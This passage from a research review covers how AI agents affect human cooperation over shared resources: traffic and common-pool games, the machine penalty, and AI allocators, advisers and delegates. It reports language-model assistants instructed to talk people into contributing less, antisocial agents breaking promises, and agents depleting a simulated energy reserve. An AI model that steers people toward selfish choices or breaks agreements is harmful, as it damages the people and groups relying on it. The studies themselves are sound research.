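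Learning also takes time. People in the rooms with 15 agents could spend several mornings on the wrong road and still do well later, because both roads were unchanged the next day. But on a lake where most fishers take too much, a month's delay can make recovery impossible.

The common-pool game of Willis and colleagues shows what a lasting stock changes. Each player takes either an equal share of the whole stock or half of such a share. If a proportion *c* of the players always take the half share, the game's growth rule implies that the stock settles at

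(3 − 2/*c*) / *c*

of its capacity. If everyone takes the half share, *c* is 1 and the stock stays full. Now suppose the game has 20 seats, as in the road experiment, and the agents always take the larger amount. With 5 agents, the stock settles at only 44 per cent of capacity even if all 15 people hold back. When *c* is two-thirds or less, the stock dwindles towards zero, so with 10 or 15 agents the people can't save it. On the roads, the people could fully offset the behaviour of either 5 or 10 agents.

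Part of this contrast comes from the game's rules, which do not let a player take less than a half share. People in a fishery could cut back to zero. But agents also differ in how well they compensate when they can. In the lake game of Kumar and colleagues, for example, the four ordinary agents never fully offset a single antisocial member.

People on their own are much less reliable at managing a renewable stock than at sharing roads. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues, 2020), 31 groups in China and Spain harvested a virtual forest for profit. Only two groups, one in each country, settled at the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace indefinitely. In the road task, all twelve human groups stayed near the best split. The two tasks differ in many ways besides the stock,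 but there is little reason in these results to expect that people who balance traffic will also manage a fishery.

Other players may also make it harder to learn how to manage a resource. According to *Social dynamics interfere with learning how to manage resources* (2026), people who had practised alone later did better in a single-player resource game than people who had practised with partners. Compared with no practice, practising with sustainable or unsustainable partners helped, but practising with conditional cooperators did not. The agents on the roads were extremely predictable, which probably made it easier for people to adapt. Agents that change their catch as the stock falls, or after a discussion, might be harder to learn from.

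### More agents do not always mean a larger effect

The average trip in the road experiment barely changed between 0 and 10 agents, then rose by 9 minutes with 15 agents and by another 25 minutes when all 20 participants were agents. The increase comes after the halfway point because, when agents are the majority and all take the same road, too few people remain to balance the traffic by taking the other road. An experiment with only 5 or 10 agents would have shown almost no effect on the group's average trip.

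The effect of a warning can also reverse as more agents receive it. In a side experiment without people, Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to some of 20 agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest. The average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned. It fell to 65 with 5 warned agents, then rose to 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. About 70 per cent of the agents that see travel times choose yesterday's faster road, which overcrowds it. A few agents avoiding that road correct the imbalance, but too many overcrowd the other road.

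Mixed groups of people and agents produced a more complicated pattern in a game with no shared resource. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 24 players describe the same abstract figure, made of simple geometric pieces, in one sentence. Players were paired at random in each of 40 rounds and saw their partner's description afterwards. They earned more the closer the two descriptions were in meaning. The agents ran on a version of Qwen2.5 that can process images. The study measured consensus as the average similarity of all the players' final descriptions, where identical descriptions score 1.

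| Agents among 24 players | Consensus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

With 3 agents, the agents seem to have adapted to the people, although three agents are too few to be sure. With 8 or more, people moved further towards the agents' way of describing the figure than the agents moved towards theirs. At 8 and 12 agents, the two groups still described it differently. With 18, the six people largely adopted the agents' language.

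The agents influenced people partly because they were similar to one another. They began with nearly the same description and changed it less than people did. Identical models can therefore pull people towards a shared convention in this game, because it rewards matching others. In the road game, they led people to make the opposite choice because matching was penalised.

The groups with 3 and 18 agents reached similar scores but agreed on different descriptions. The group with 3 agents described the figure as something like a sitting rabbit. The group with 18 listed triangles and squares, and its people were less satisfied with the result. Like the average trip on the roads, the group's score doesn't show who adapted to whom.

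These results are fragile because the researchers ran only one session for each number of agents, so a difference between 3 and 8 agents could also be a difference between two sets of people. Two more sessions with 8 agents, who were told either to copy their partners more or to keep to their own wording, also reached a weak consensus, which gives some support for the dip in the middle. But when the researchers used a smaller version of the model for the 8 agents, consensus rose to 0.73. The number of agents it takes to disrupt a group therefore depends on the model.

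For a fishery, the experiment is most relevant to the discussion before fishing begins. A mixed group may have to agree on a catch limit, and the number of agents could affect whether it reaches an agreement and whose proposal prevails. But keeping to the agreement is in everyone's interest in the description game, whereas each fisher can still gain by breaking it.

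## How people treat artificial members of their group

On the two roads, people adapted to agents they could not identify and whose number they misjudged. People sharing a fishery, however, might know which members are agents, and this could change how much fish they are willing to leave. People tend to cooperate less with a machine than with a person, which researchers call the machine penalty.

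People might cooperate less with an artificial partner because it is artificial, or because of how it behaves. An experiment can separate these causes by changing only the partner's label or only its behaviour. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with learning algorithms that either mimicked people or maximised profit. They found that people's cooperation depended on both the type of opponent and its strategy.

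### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

A player in a prisoner's dilemma may defect out of fear that the partner will defect, or to take advantage of a partner who is likely to cooperate. When the partner is a machine, the evidence points mostly to the second motive. In nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Deroy and colleagues, 2021), people played with another person or an AI agent. They expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it, according to *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026). In two such games, people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but people in Japan treated both alike.

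Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, asked laboratory players what they expected their partners to do. Some played with other people and some with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. In one-shot games, people were equally likely to cooperate with either. In games repeated for a fixed number of rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent. Players who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to defect against an agent than against a person.

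This result is hard to reconcile with the summary by Anwar and Georgalos, who say the machine penalty is clearest in one-shot games without communication. Repetition may give people time to notice that an agent keeps cooperating and to exploit it, but that wouldn't explain a penalty in one-shot games.

### One bot among three people

Most of this evidence comes from pairs. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) instead tested a group of three people and a scripted bot over ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens per round. The software multiplied all contributions by 1.5 and split the result equally among the four players, so a player got back 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed.

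The final sample had 236 participants. The researchers told 114 of them that the fourth player was human and 122 that it was an AI. The bot followed one of three rules: contribute everything, contribute nothing, or match the group's average contribution from the previous round. After each round, participants saw the group's total contribution but not each member's.

Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels, although the researchers had predicted lower contributions with the AI label. In the statistical model, people who saw the AI label contributed 0.4 tokens less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a member of their former group, cooperation did not differ significantly by label either.

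The bot's behaviour also made no significant difference. This is more surprising, because a bot that contributes everything adds 37.5 tokens to each person's earnings every round, while one that contributes nothing adds none. If the people contribute 40 tokens each, then each person's three fellow players contribute an average of 60 tokens with the generous bot and about 27 with the free-riding one.

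But people reacted only weakly to how much others contributed. For each extra token the others contributed on average, a participant contributed about 0.14 tokens more in the next round. If that average includes the bot, the 33-token gap between the two bots would change a person's next contribution by less than 5 tokens. People would then hardly react to whether a member contributes everything or nothing, so the game is probably not a sensitive test of how they react to that member's label.

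### Why the labels may still matter

A study may find no statistically significant difference because there is none or because the study is too small to detect one. Mutzner and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case 5 tokens. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the AI label ran from 3.75 tokens fewer to 2.95 tokens more. This is within the margin, so the test ruled out a difference larger than 5 tokens.

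The equivalence test is better evidence than the non-significant difference alone, but the researchers had not registered it in advance. Its margin is also 5 per cent of the most a player could contribute, which is about 12 per cent of the typical contribution of 41 tokens. A drop of that size would matter in many settings.

The model also treats the three people in a group as independent, although they respond to each other. If their contributions are correlated in ways the model doesn't explain, the interval is too narrow. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.3 would widen it to between 4.6 tokens less and 3.8 more, and the result would still pass. At 0.5, the lower end would be 5.1 tokens less, and the result would fail.

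The model also compares people with the same recent history of contributions and leaves out the first round, when they knew the label but had not yet seen anyone play. If the label lowered contributions at the start and they stayed low, part of the label's effect would appear in the model as an effect of past contributions. But average contributions were similar from the beginning, so a large hidden effect is unlikely.

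Forty-four participants (18.6 per cent) said they had doubted the description of their group, and the "human" label was false. Excluding all 44 moved the estimated effect about 2 tokens further towards lower contributions with an AI, but the effect was still well within the range expected by chance.

The scripted bot behaved the same way under both labels, which made the comparison clean. Scripting also limits how far the result applies to language-model agents, which can negotiate. Even the bot that matched the average gave people little reason to contribute. If it averaged the three people's contributions, an extra token from one person would make it contribute a third of a token more, which would return 0.125 tokens to that person. In the mimicry model of Hintze and Adami, the agents copy a single person, so that person's choice has much more influence.

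### Agents that talk

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before each choice, the partners sent each other two messages. Some students played with other students, and the rest played with GPT-4 agents prompted to adopt one of three personas: cooperative (valuing both players' payoffs), selfish (valuing only their own) or fair (valuing both but putting their own interests somewhat ahead).

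Two cooperating players earned 70 points each, and two defecting players earned 40 each. If only one defected, that player earned 80 and the other 10. Defecting against a partner who cooperated therefore raised a player's score by 10 points and lowered the partner's by 60. Defecting against a partner who also defected raised the player's score by 30.

People cooperated less with agents than people in all-human pairs did with each other. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals typically differ.

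| Agent's persona | Partner identified as a machine | Partner described as "intelligent machines or humans" |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Cooperative | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Selfish | 0.97 | 0.46 |

People cooperated less with selfish agents, which makes sense because those agents usually defected. Fear can't easily explain the gap for cooperative agents, because they almost always cooperated and kept their promises, and people could see this in the results of each round. People seem to have exploited these agents because they could, even though defecting against one gained them only 10 points, worth 0.6 yuan.

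The fair agents closed the gap even though they sometimes broke agreements, and perhaps because they did. Experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of these breaches to aversion to risk or unequal outcomes. Across all three personas, people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to partners who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't cooperate.

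The experiment doesn't isolate that explanation, because the persona prompt changed the agents' messages as well as their choices. The fair agents also reached more agreements with people than the other agents, and people may have responded to the way they argued for cooperation. A test would need agents that send the same messages but differ in how often they break their promises.

Withholding the agents' identity appears to reduce the penalty, but in the right-hand column, people in all-human pairs also knew that their partner might be a machine. If this made them more guarded, the penalty would shrink even if no one cooperated more with agents.

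People treated talking agents that kept their word more favourably in other experiments. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 per cent of people proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner, human or AI, consistently did the same. The students in China may have treated dependable agents worse because they met a new partner every round, so an agent they had cheated could not retaliate.

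Anwar and Georgalos had 126 people play repeated games with GPT-5.2 and chat with it either before every round or only before the first. They also found high cooperation. Their human comparison came from an earlier experiment with 108 people, so any difference between the two experiments could come from the participants or the laboratory as well as from the AI.

### When other people may be using AI

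Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested whether AI can affect a group that has no artificial member. Groups of four people played a public goods game once. Each person had 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. The main comparison is between 161 people who were not allowed to use AI themselves. The researchers told 81 of them that the ban applied to the whole group, and the other 80 that some members might decide with AI's help.

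People who thought others might use AI contributed 7.4 tokens on average, about 22 per cent less than the 9.5 in the other group. The evidence for this difference is modest. The researchers had registered a prediction that contributions would fall, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.042. A two-sided test would give roughly twice that, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

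Fear that others would free-ride doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop. People expected others to contribute 7.3 tokens if AI was possible and 7.8 if it was not, a small and non-significant difference. Their estimate of what others would consider an appropriate contribution fell more, from 8.6 tokens to 6.6. They also felt less close to members who might use AI (5 on an 11-point scale) than to members who could not (6.2).

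The participants also said how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The share who would contribute more when others did was 73 per cent in the group without AI and 80 per cent in the group where AI was possible, which was not a significant difference. But where AI was possible, these conditional cooperators raised their contributions less steeply as others contributed more.

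The same people then played a game in which a team's result depended on its least diligent member. With the possibility of AI, effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4, out of a possible 20. The researchers had expected it to rise, because a clever adviser might point out that everyone gains if everyone works hard. People became less willing to invest in the group even though, if everyone else worked hard, doing so did not conflict with their own interest.

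Unequal rules may explain part of the effect. People who thought others might use AI knew they couldn't use it themselves, which may have seemed unfair. A control group in which only some members could use a calculator or consult a friend would show whether AI itself matters.

People could not know what advice the AI would give, either. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods decision 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended paying nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended paying nothing in 43 cases and paying everything in 54.

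### What could explain the conflicting results

The four main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Players | Rounds | Talk | What people knew | Who received the artificial player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | 3 people, 1 bot | 10, same group | None | A "human" or "AI" label, and group totals | Not stated |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | 2 | One-shot and repeated | None reported | Partner was an agent acting for a person | The agent represented a person |
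| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 10, new partner each time | Four messages per round | Partner was a machine, or could be either | Not stated |
| Atella-Suri and Kube | 4 people | 1 | None | Some members might use AI | No artificial player |

Group size may explain much of the conflict between the experiments with pairs and the experiment with groups. In a pair, the machine is the only other player who benefits when a person cooperates. In the groups of Mutzner and colleagues, each token contributed gives 0.375 to the bot and a total of 0.75 to the other two people. If people care less about a machine's earnings, labelling one of the other three members as an AI should therefore have about a third of the effect of labelling all three. For example, if people contributed 6 fewer tokens when all the others were machines, they would contribute 2 fewer with one machine, which is within the interval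 that Mutzner and colleagues found.

Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority protects cooperation. They cite a 2025 experiment by Kinga Makovi and others, which found a clear machine penalty in groups whose members believed all their partners were machines. Letting people punish each other raised cooperation with the supposed machines but did not remove the gap, whereas combining rewards and punishments did.

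A related explanation is that people could not see what the AI did. They saw only group totals, so they could not tell whether a low figure was due to the AI or another person, and they had no reason to respond to the AI separately. In a pair, each player knows what the partner chose. The group experiment changed both the number of players and the visibility of their choices, so it cannot show which change weakened the penalty.

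Whether a game is repeated explains less, since people cooperated less with agents in repeated games in Spain and in single encounters in China, and contributed less in the one-shot game in Bonn. Talk isn't enough to close the gap either, because people took advantage of the cooperative agents in China even though those agents talked fluently. The results of Wang and colleagues cover only games with messages, so they don't show how large the gap would have been without them.

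The evidence on disclosure is mixed. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2019 experiment in which bots got people to cooperate more than human partners did, until people learned they were playing with a bot. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Fabian Dvorak and others in which AI took over one partner's decision. Trust and cooperation fell when people knew this, but not when they were unsure whether it had happened. But in Bonn, uncertainty was enough to lower contributions. The difference could be because people there had to follow a rule that others might not be following.

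Who receives a machine's earnings deserves more attention. In the game of Mutzner and colleagues, a contributed token becomes 1.5 tokens for the group, but the three people receive only 1.125 of these. If nobody keeps the bot's share, contributing benefits people much less than it appears to. Participants who thought about this would have had a reason to contribute less under the AI label. But in the experiment of Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, people exploited agents more than humans even though the agents represented people. Telling participants that someone will bear the loss may therefore not be enough to protect an agent from exploitation.

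### What people might do on a lake

None of these experiments has a stock that can run out, so their implications for harvesting are inferences.

Mutzner and colleagues' result suggests that labelling one of five fishers as an AI would change people's catches very little if they saw only the total catch. It also suggests that people would not compensate for an agent that overfishes. If the agent takes 14 tons instead of 10, each person sees the average catch of the other four players rise by 1 ton. At the rate found in the public goods game, each person would then take 0.14 tons more the next month, although keeping the lake full would require each of them to take 1 ton less. In GovSim the mayor announces every player's catch, which might lead people to single out the agent.

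Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' findings imply that people would take more when they expect an agent to take less. As in the theoretical models, the danger is that people misjudge how much the agent will leave.

The number of agents could matter even if each agent fishes exactly as a person would. Suppose fewer than 50 tons remain after fishing, so that a ton left in the water becomes two tons the next month, and the five fishers share those equally. For each ton a person leaves, the people together get back 1.2 tons if two of the fishers are agents, but only 0.8 if three are. People who ignore the agents' catches and look only one month ahead would therefore stop seeing a benefit from restraint once agents make up more than half the group. If each agent's catch belonged to a person, people as a group would get back both tons, but the Spanish experiment suggests that not everyone would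 count the agents' catches as people's.

Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would show more restraint towards agents that negotiate and sometimes retaliate than towards agents that always hold back. On a lake, however, retaliating by taking more fish uses up the stock, as mimicry does.

The Bonn experiment suggests that people would take more fish if they thought other fishers might be consulting AI, even with no AI agent in the group. The drop in contributions cannot be used to estimate how much more they would take. People could also behave differently when harvesting, because watching the stock shrink gives them a reason for restraint that a one-shot public goods game does not.

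## AI as allocator, adviser or delegate

AI can affect a shared resource without competing for it. It can act as an allocator that divides the resource among people, an adviser that tells them how much to take, or a delegate that plays in a person's place. Allocators and advisers harvest nothing for themselves, and a delegate's harvest belongs to the person it plays for.

### An allocator for a pool of flowers

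Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested an allocator on groups of four people sharing a pool of 200 flowers. Each round, the allocator divides the pool among the players. They keep some of their flowers as earnings and return the rest, which grow by 40 per cent. The pool can't exceed 200 flowers or recover once it is empty.

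The allocator is a small neural network, not a language model. Its nine inputs are the pool's size and the last allotment and last return of each of the four players. Its five outputs are the share for each player and the share that stays in the pool. It was trained only on this game and exchanges no messages with the players.

A full pool stays full if every player keeps 29 per cent of the flowers they receive. Players who receive 50 flowers each then keep about 14 and return about 36, and the 143 returned flowers grow back to 200. If one player keeps all 50 instead, that player earns about 36 more that round, and the next round starts with 150 flowers. If the allocator splits these equally, each of the four players receives 12.5 fewer than before.

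Flowers grow only if people return them, unlike fish, which grow when left in a lake. The allocator therefore can't save the pool by handing out fewer flowers. It has to get people to return enough.

Koster and colleagues compared the allocator with three hand-designed rules. The equal rule gives each player a quarter of the pool, so a player who returns nothing still receives a share of what others return. The proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round. A player who returns nothing in one round therefore receives nothing in the next, has nothing to return, and is permanently excluded. The mixed rule averages the two.

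To train the allocator, the researchers first recorded more than 500 games played by other people and used them to train imitation models, networks that predict what share of an allotment a person will return. The allocator then played simulated games with four of these models. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error towards a higher score, tuned the allocator to maximise the total number of flowers the players kept over 40 rounds.

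The first experiment then tested the finished allocator on 640 new participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each rule. Participants played 40 rounds without knowing in advance how many there would be.

| Rule | Games that lasted with at least one active player | Games that lasted with all four | Inequality of earnings (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
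| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained allocator | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

In the paper, the 55 per cent could refer to all the allocator's games or only to those that lasted, but only the first reading gives a whole number of groups. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because nearly everyone earned little.

Koster and colleagues report that groups earned about 150 per cent more with the allocator than under the proportional rule, the best of the three alternatives. The pool did not last significantly longer, however. The allocator did better because it kept more people in the game. In simulations, a player left alone with the pool returned more flowers than necessary, and any growth above 200 was wasted.

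### The policy and a simpler version of it

The allocator divided a large pool fairly equally, but when the pool was small it favoured those who returned more. It often gave free-riders nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer that let them start returning flowers again. To check that it was responding to the pool's size, the researchers gave it false figures for that size in simulated games. Its offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule when the figure was 90 per cent too low, and more equal when the figure was too high.

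Koster and colleagues then wrote a rule that people could understand. If the pool holds *R* flowers, a player receives

*w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · (the player's share of the last round's returns), with *w* = (*R*/200)²².

The researchers chose the exponent 22 because it produced the highest earnings in simulations. It makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full, as the allotment of a player who returned nothing in the last round shows:

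| Flowers in the pool | Weight on equal shares (*w*) | Allotment after returning nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 160 | 0.7% | 0.3 |

Readmitting players earlier would give them too few flowers to make a useful return.

In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under this rule as with the allocator, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then trained a new allocator on more data and compared it with the simpler rule, testing each in 80 groups. Groups earned more with the new allocator, but less equally. Players clearly preferred the simpler rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. However, the instructions explained how the rule worked but gave only the allocator's aim, so the explanation may account for some of this preference.

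In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third with the new allocator and fell under the proportional rule, even though the groups under that rule had read that keeping 29 per cent would sustain the pool indefinitely. They had also read that a player could earn more by keeping more than that.

This evidence is strong by the standards of the field because it comes from several experiments with new participants, and the statistical tests compare whole groups. But the players could never take more than the allocator gave them, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the usual common-pool game. On the lake, an allotment would be a catch quota. If fishers can't exceed their quotas, a fixed rule that hands out half the stock each month is enough to sustain it. The flower game does not test the harder case, where players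 can ignore their allotments. A later study, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), extends trained allocators to overlapping local pools, but only with simulated players.

### An adviser that can argue either way

Advisers have less power, because people can ignore them. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) gave language-model assistants to people in a collective-risk game. The 1,283 participants played five rounds, usually in groups of five. Each player had 10 tokens per round, and the group's target was 6 tokens per player. A group that fell short had an 80 per cent chance of losing everything its members had kept that round. Each player therefore kept 4 tokens if everyone contributed 6, but only 1 on average if everyone contributed 5.

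Players entered a provisional contribution, chatted with the assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made their final choice. The researchers instructed some assistants to encourage higher contributions and others lower ones. Half the assistants of each kind tailored their arguments to the player's answers on a test of concern for others. In other groups, players saw either a fixed message urging cooperation or no message.

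| Influence on the group | Targets met, out of 5 | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 |
| Assistant urging more | 4.29 | 6.62 |
| Assistant urging more, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 |
| Assistant urging less | 2.54 | 5.62 |
| Assistant urging less, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 |

The tailored selfish assistant lowered contributions by only 0.9 tokens, but groups met their targets little more than half as often. Without advice, people contributed barely more than the target required, so a small reduction often made a group miss it. The cooperative assistants' effect faded after the first round, while the selfish assistants' effect lasted throughout the game.

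Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish persuasion is more persistent than cooperative persuasion, but the comparison isn't quite even. The selfish assistants typically suggested paying 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested paying only 1 token more. Groups without advice already met three-quarters of their targets, which left much more room for harm than for improvement. Once a group is meeting its target, paying more is a waste, so players also had good reason to stop following the cooperative advice.

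In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in their experiment with pre-filled extraction amounts. The effect of a low amount faded faster than that of a high one.

In Møller and colleagues' game, a missed target costs the group one round's earnings. On the lake, the damage would accumulate. If advisers persuaded five fishers to take 11 tons each a month instead of 10, the stock would fall from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30, and run out in the fourth month.

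Ordinary advice may have much less effect than deliberate persuasion. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after chatting with a chatbot, £28.30 after chatting with another person and £30.40 without advice, but the differences were not significant. The chatbot was instructed to give advice but not told which choice to favour. Because a donation is an individual decision, the experiment can't show how one person's advice affects a group.

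The chatbot also answered differently in conversation than when asked directly. When the researchers put the decision to it directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as human advisers. The answers that Atella-Suri and Kube got by asking chatbots a single question about a public goods game may therefore not match what those chatbots would advise someone who talks the decision over with them.

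### Delegates that play for a person

A delegate makes the choices itself, but a person decides in advance how it will play. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups of six had ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 units, with a 90 per cent risk of losing everything if they fell short. Some participants chose one of five scripted agents. Three of these contributed a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units, depending on the agent). Another contributed only when the others' total in the previous round was 10 or less, which compensates for low contributions, and the fifth only when that total was 10 or more, which rewards high ones. Other participants programmed an agent by choosing its first contribution, a threshold, and its contributions when the others were above, at or below that threshold. Nobody could change an agent during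 the game.

| Who played | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six chosen agents | 13 of 15 |
| Six self-programmed agents | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Delegation seems to have helped, but with so few groups the difference could easily be due to chance. Payoffs also varied more among participants who delegated. Most of them said they would rather play for themselves next time.

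About 41 per cent of the agents that people programmed themselves compensated for low contributions, and only about 10 per cent rewarded high ones. This is the opposite of conditional cooperation, and suggests that people plan to compensate when they choose a strategy in advance. It doesn't show that they would compensate after watching someone else overfish a shared lake.

The agents in the mixed groups came from successful groups of self-programmed agents, so they were better partners than randomly chosen agents would have been. Even so, in the five mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

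A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), complicates the case for delegation. It involved 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 per cent risk. After the first game, the researchers announced a second, for which people who had delegated could reprogram their agents.

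When each round offered five possible contributions, from 0 to 4, 91 per cent of groups that played for themselves met the target in both games, compared with around half of the delegating groups. When the only options were 0, 2 and 4, success rates did not differ significantly, although delegating groups contributed more.

Delegating groups had trouble hitting the target precisely. If one group contributes 70 units and another contributes 90, they average the target of 80, but the first group still fails. People who play for themselves can watch the total and adjust, while a badly matched set of programs keeps contributing too much or too little until the end.

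Delegation seemed to help people recover from failure. Participants whose agents had failed in the first game programmed them to contribute more in the second, whereas groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to contribute less. But only seven groups without agents had failed, so this comparison is based on little data.

Committing to a strategy in advance could stop people who fish the same lake from retaliating when one of them overfishes. But a delegate programmed to take 10 tons a month would keep taking 10 even after the stock had fallen too low to support that catch. To be useful, a delegate would have to adjust its catch to the stock, or its owner would have to be able to override it.

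All of these delegates were scripted. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people expect of a language model that decides for someone, but it uses games about dividing money rather than sharing a resource.

### Rules, costs and overrides

The roles differ in who controls the AI and who pays for restraint:

| Role | Who sets the rule | Who bears the cost of restraint | Can people override it? |
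|---|---|---|---|
| Allocator | Researchers set the goal, and training produces the rule | The people whose allotments it cuts, and those who return flowers | No, they only choose how much to return |
| Adviser | Researchers write its instructions | The person who follows the advice | Yes, in every round |
| Delegate | The person it plays for chooses or programs it | That person | Not during a game |
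| Fellow user | Whoever chooses the model and writes its prompt | The agent's seat, or the person who owns its harvest | No, they can only change their own use or negotiate |

Who bears the cost can change what people ask an AI to do. In Hintze and Adami's model, people keep their own money and make agents contribute, because the agents pay for themselves. In the delegation experiments, agents' contributions came out of their owners' endowments, yet most people still programmed their agents to contribute. Missing the target could cost them everything they had left, which gave them a reason to do so. When the cost falls on an agent whose earnings no person owns, as on the two roads, an unequal result may harm nobody, but it also gives nobody a reason to correct the agent.

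People who can override an AI can reject its good rules as well as its bad ones. Players could reject the selfish assistant's advice in every round, but many still followed it. The flower allocator worked partly because free-riders couldn't refuse a temporary exclusion. Its success doesn't show whether people would accept such an allocator if they could vote it out or take flowers without permission.

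### Dividing a resource and using it

An allocator that sustains a resource would not necessarily restrain itself as a user, because the two roles have different incentives. Suppose the flower pool is below its maximum and the equal rule applies. If a player returns one more flower, the pool gains 1.4 flowers, which the four players share equally in the next round. The player gives up 1 flower and gets 0.35 back, so a player who cares only about their own earnings does not benefit. The allocator does benefit, because its score depends on what all the players keep, and together they give up 1 flower now for up to 1.4 later.

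The allocator in Koster and colleagues' study never faced the players' choice between keeping and returning flowers, because it had no earnings to give up. The same kind of network, if retrained as a fifth player and scored only on the flowers it kept, could learn to exploit whatever the others returned. Unlike the allocator, which controlled all the allotments, a user controls only its own harvest, so its restraint may be wasted if others overharvest.

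Skill at allocation could still help an agent that uses the resource alongside people. Many agents in GovSim misjudged the later effects of a large catch, and an agent that divides a stock well may be less likely to do so. But knowing the sustainable harvest doesn't make an agent keep to it. Kumar and colleagues' antisocial agents, for example, broke their promises.

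## Measures and designs for testing mixed groups on a resource that can run out

To test whether people and agents can sustain a shared resource, such as a fishing lake, researchers have to let both harvest from it. They then need to measure the state of the resource, the group's welfare, how the harvest is distributed, and how people respond to the agents. GovSim's measures cover the first two well, but they don't separate results for people from those for agents or include how people respond.

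### Depletion against regrowth

Two groups can both survive, or both collapse, after treating a shared resource very differently, so survival alone doesn't show how they used it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also measures how far and for how long a group runs the resource down. In its simulation, four copies of a language model play small electricity producers who can draw on a shared energy reserve at night. Each agent is told to keep its own supply going, and the agents can't communicate.

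The reserve regrows by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) per round, where *S* is the stock, *K* the capacity and *r* the growth rate. Regrowth peaks at *rK*/4, when the reserve is half full. If *S*\* is this most productive level and *S*ₜ the stock left at the end of round *t*, then over *T* rounds

reserve gap = (1/*T*) Σ max(0, *S*\* − *S*ₜ) / *S*\*.

A gap of 0 means the stock never ended a round below its most productive level, and a gap of 1 means the stock was always empty. The researchers kept the agents' demand constant and changed only the growth rate, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model and setting.

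| Model | Gap, demand equal to peak regrowth | Gap, demand 10% above | Gap, demand 20% above | Average round when empty, demand 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 14.3 |

In the hardest setting, the reserve ran out in 29 of 30 runs, so a count of collapses would barely distinguish the three models. The gap shows that Grok's reserve was low for much longer. The easier settings serve as a control. The agents preserved the reserve when regrowth could meet their demand, so the prompt alone doesn't explain why they drained it at other times. A fishery can have a similar control. If the fish triple each month instead of doubling, five fishers can take 13.3 tons each, so catches of 12 tons each do no harm.

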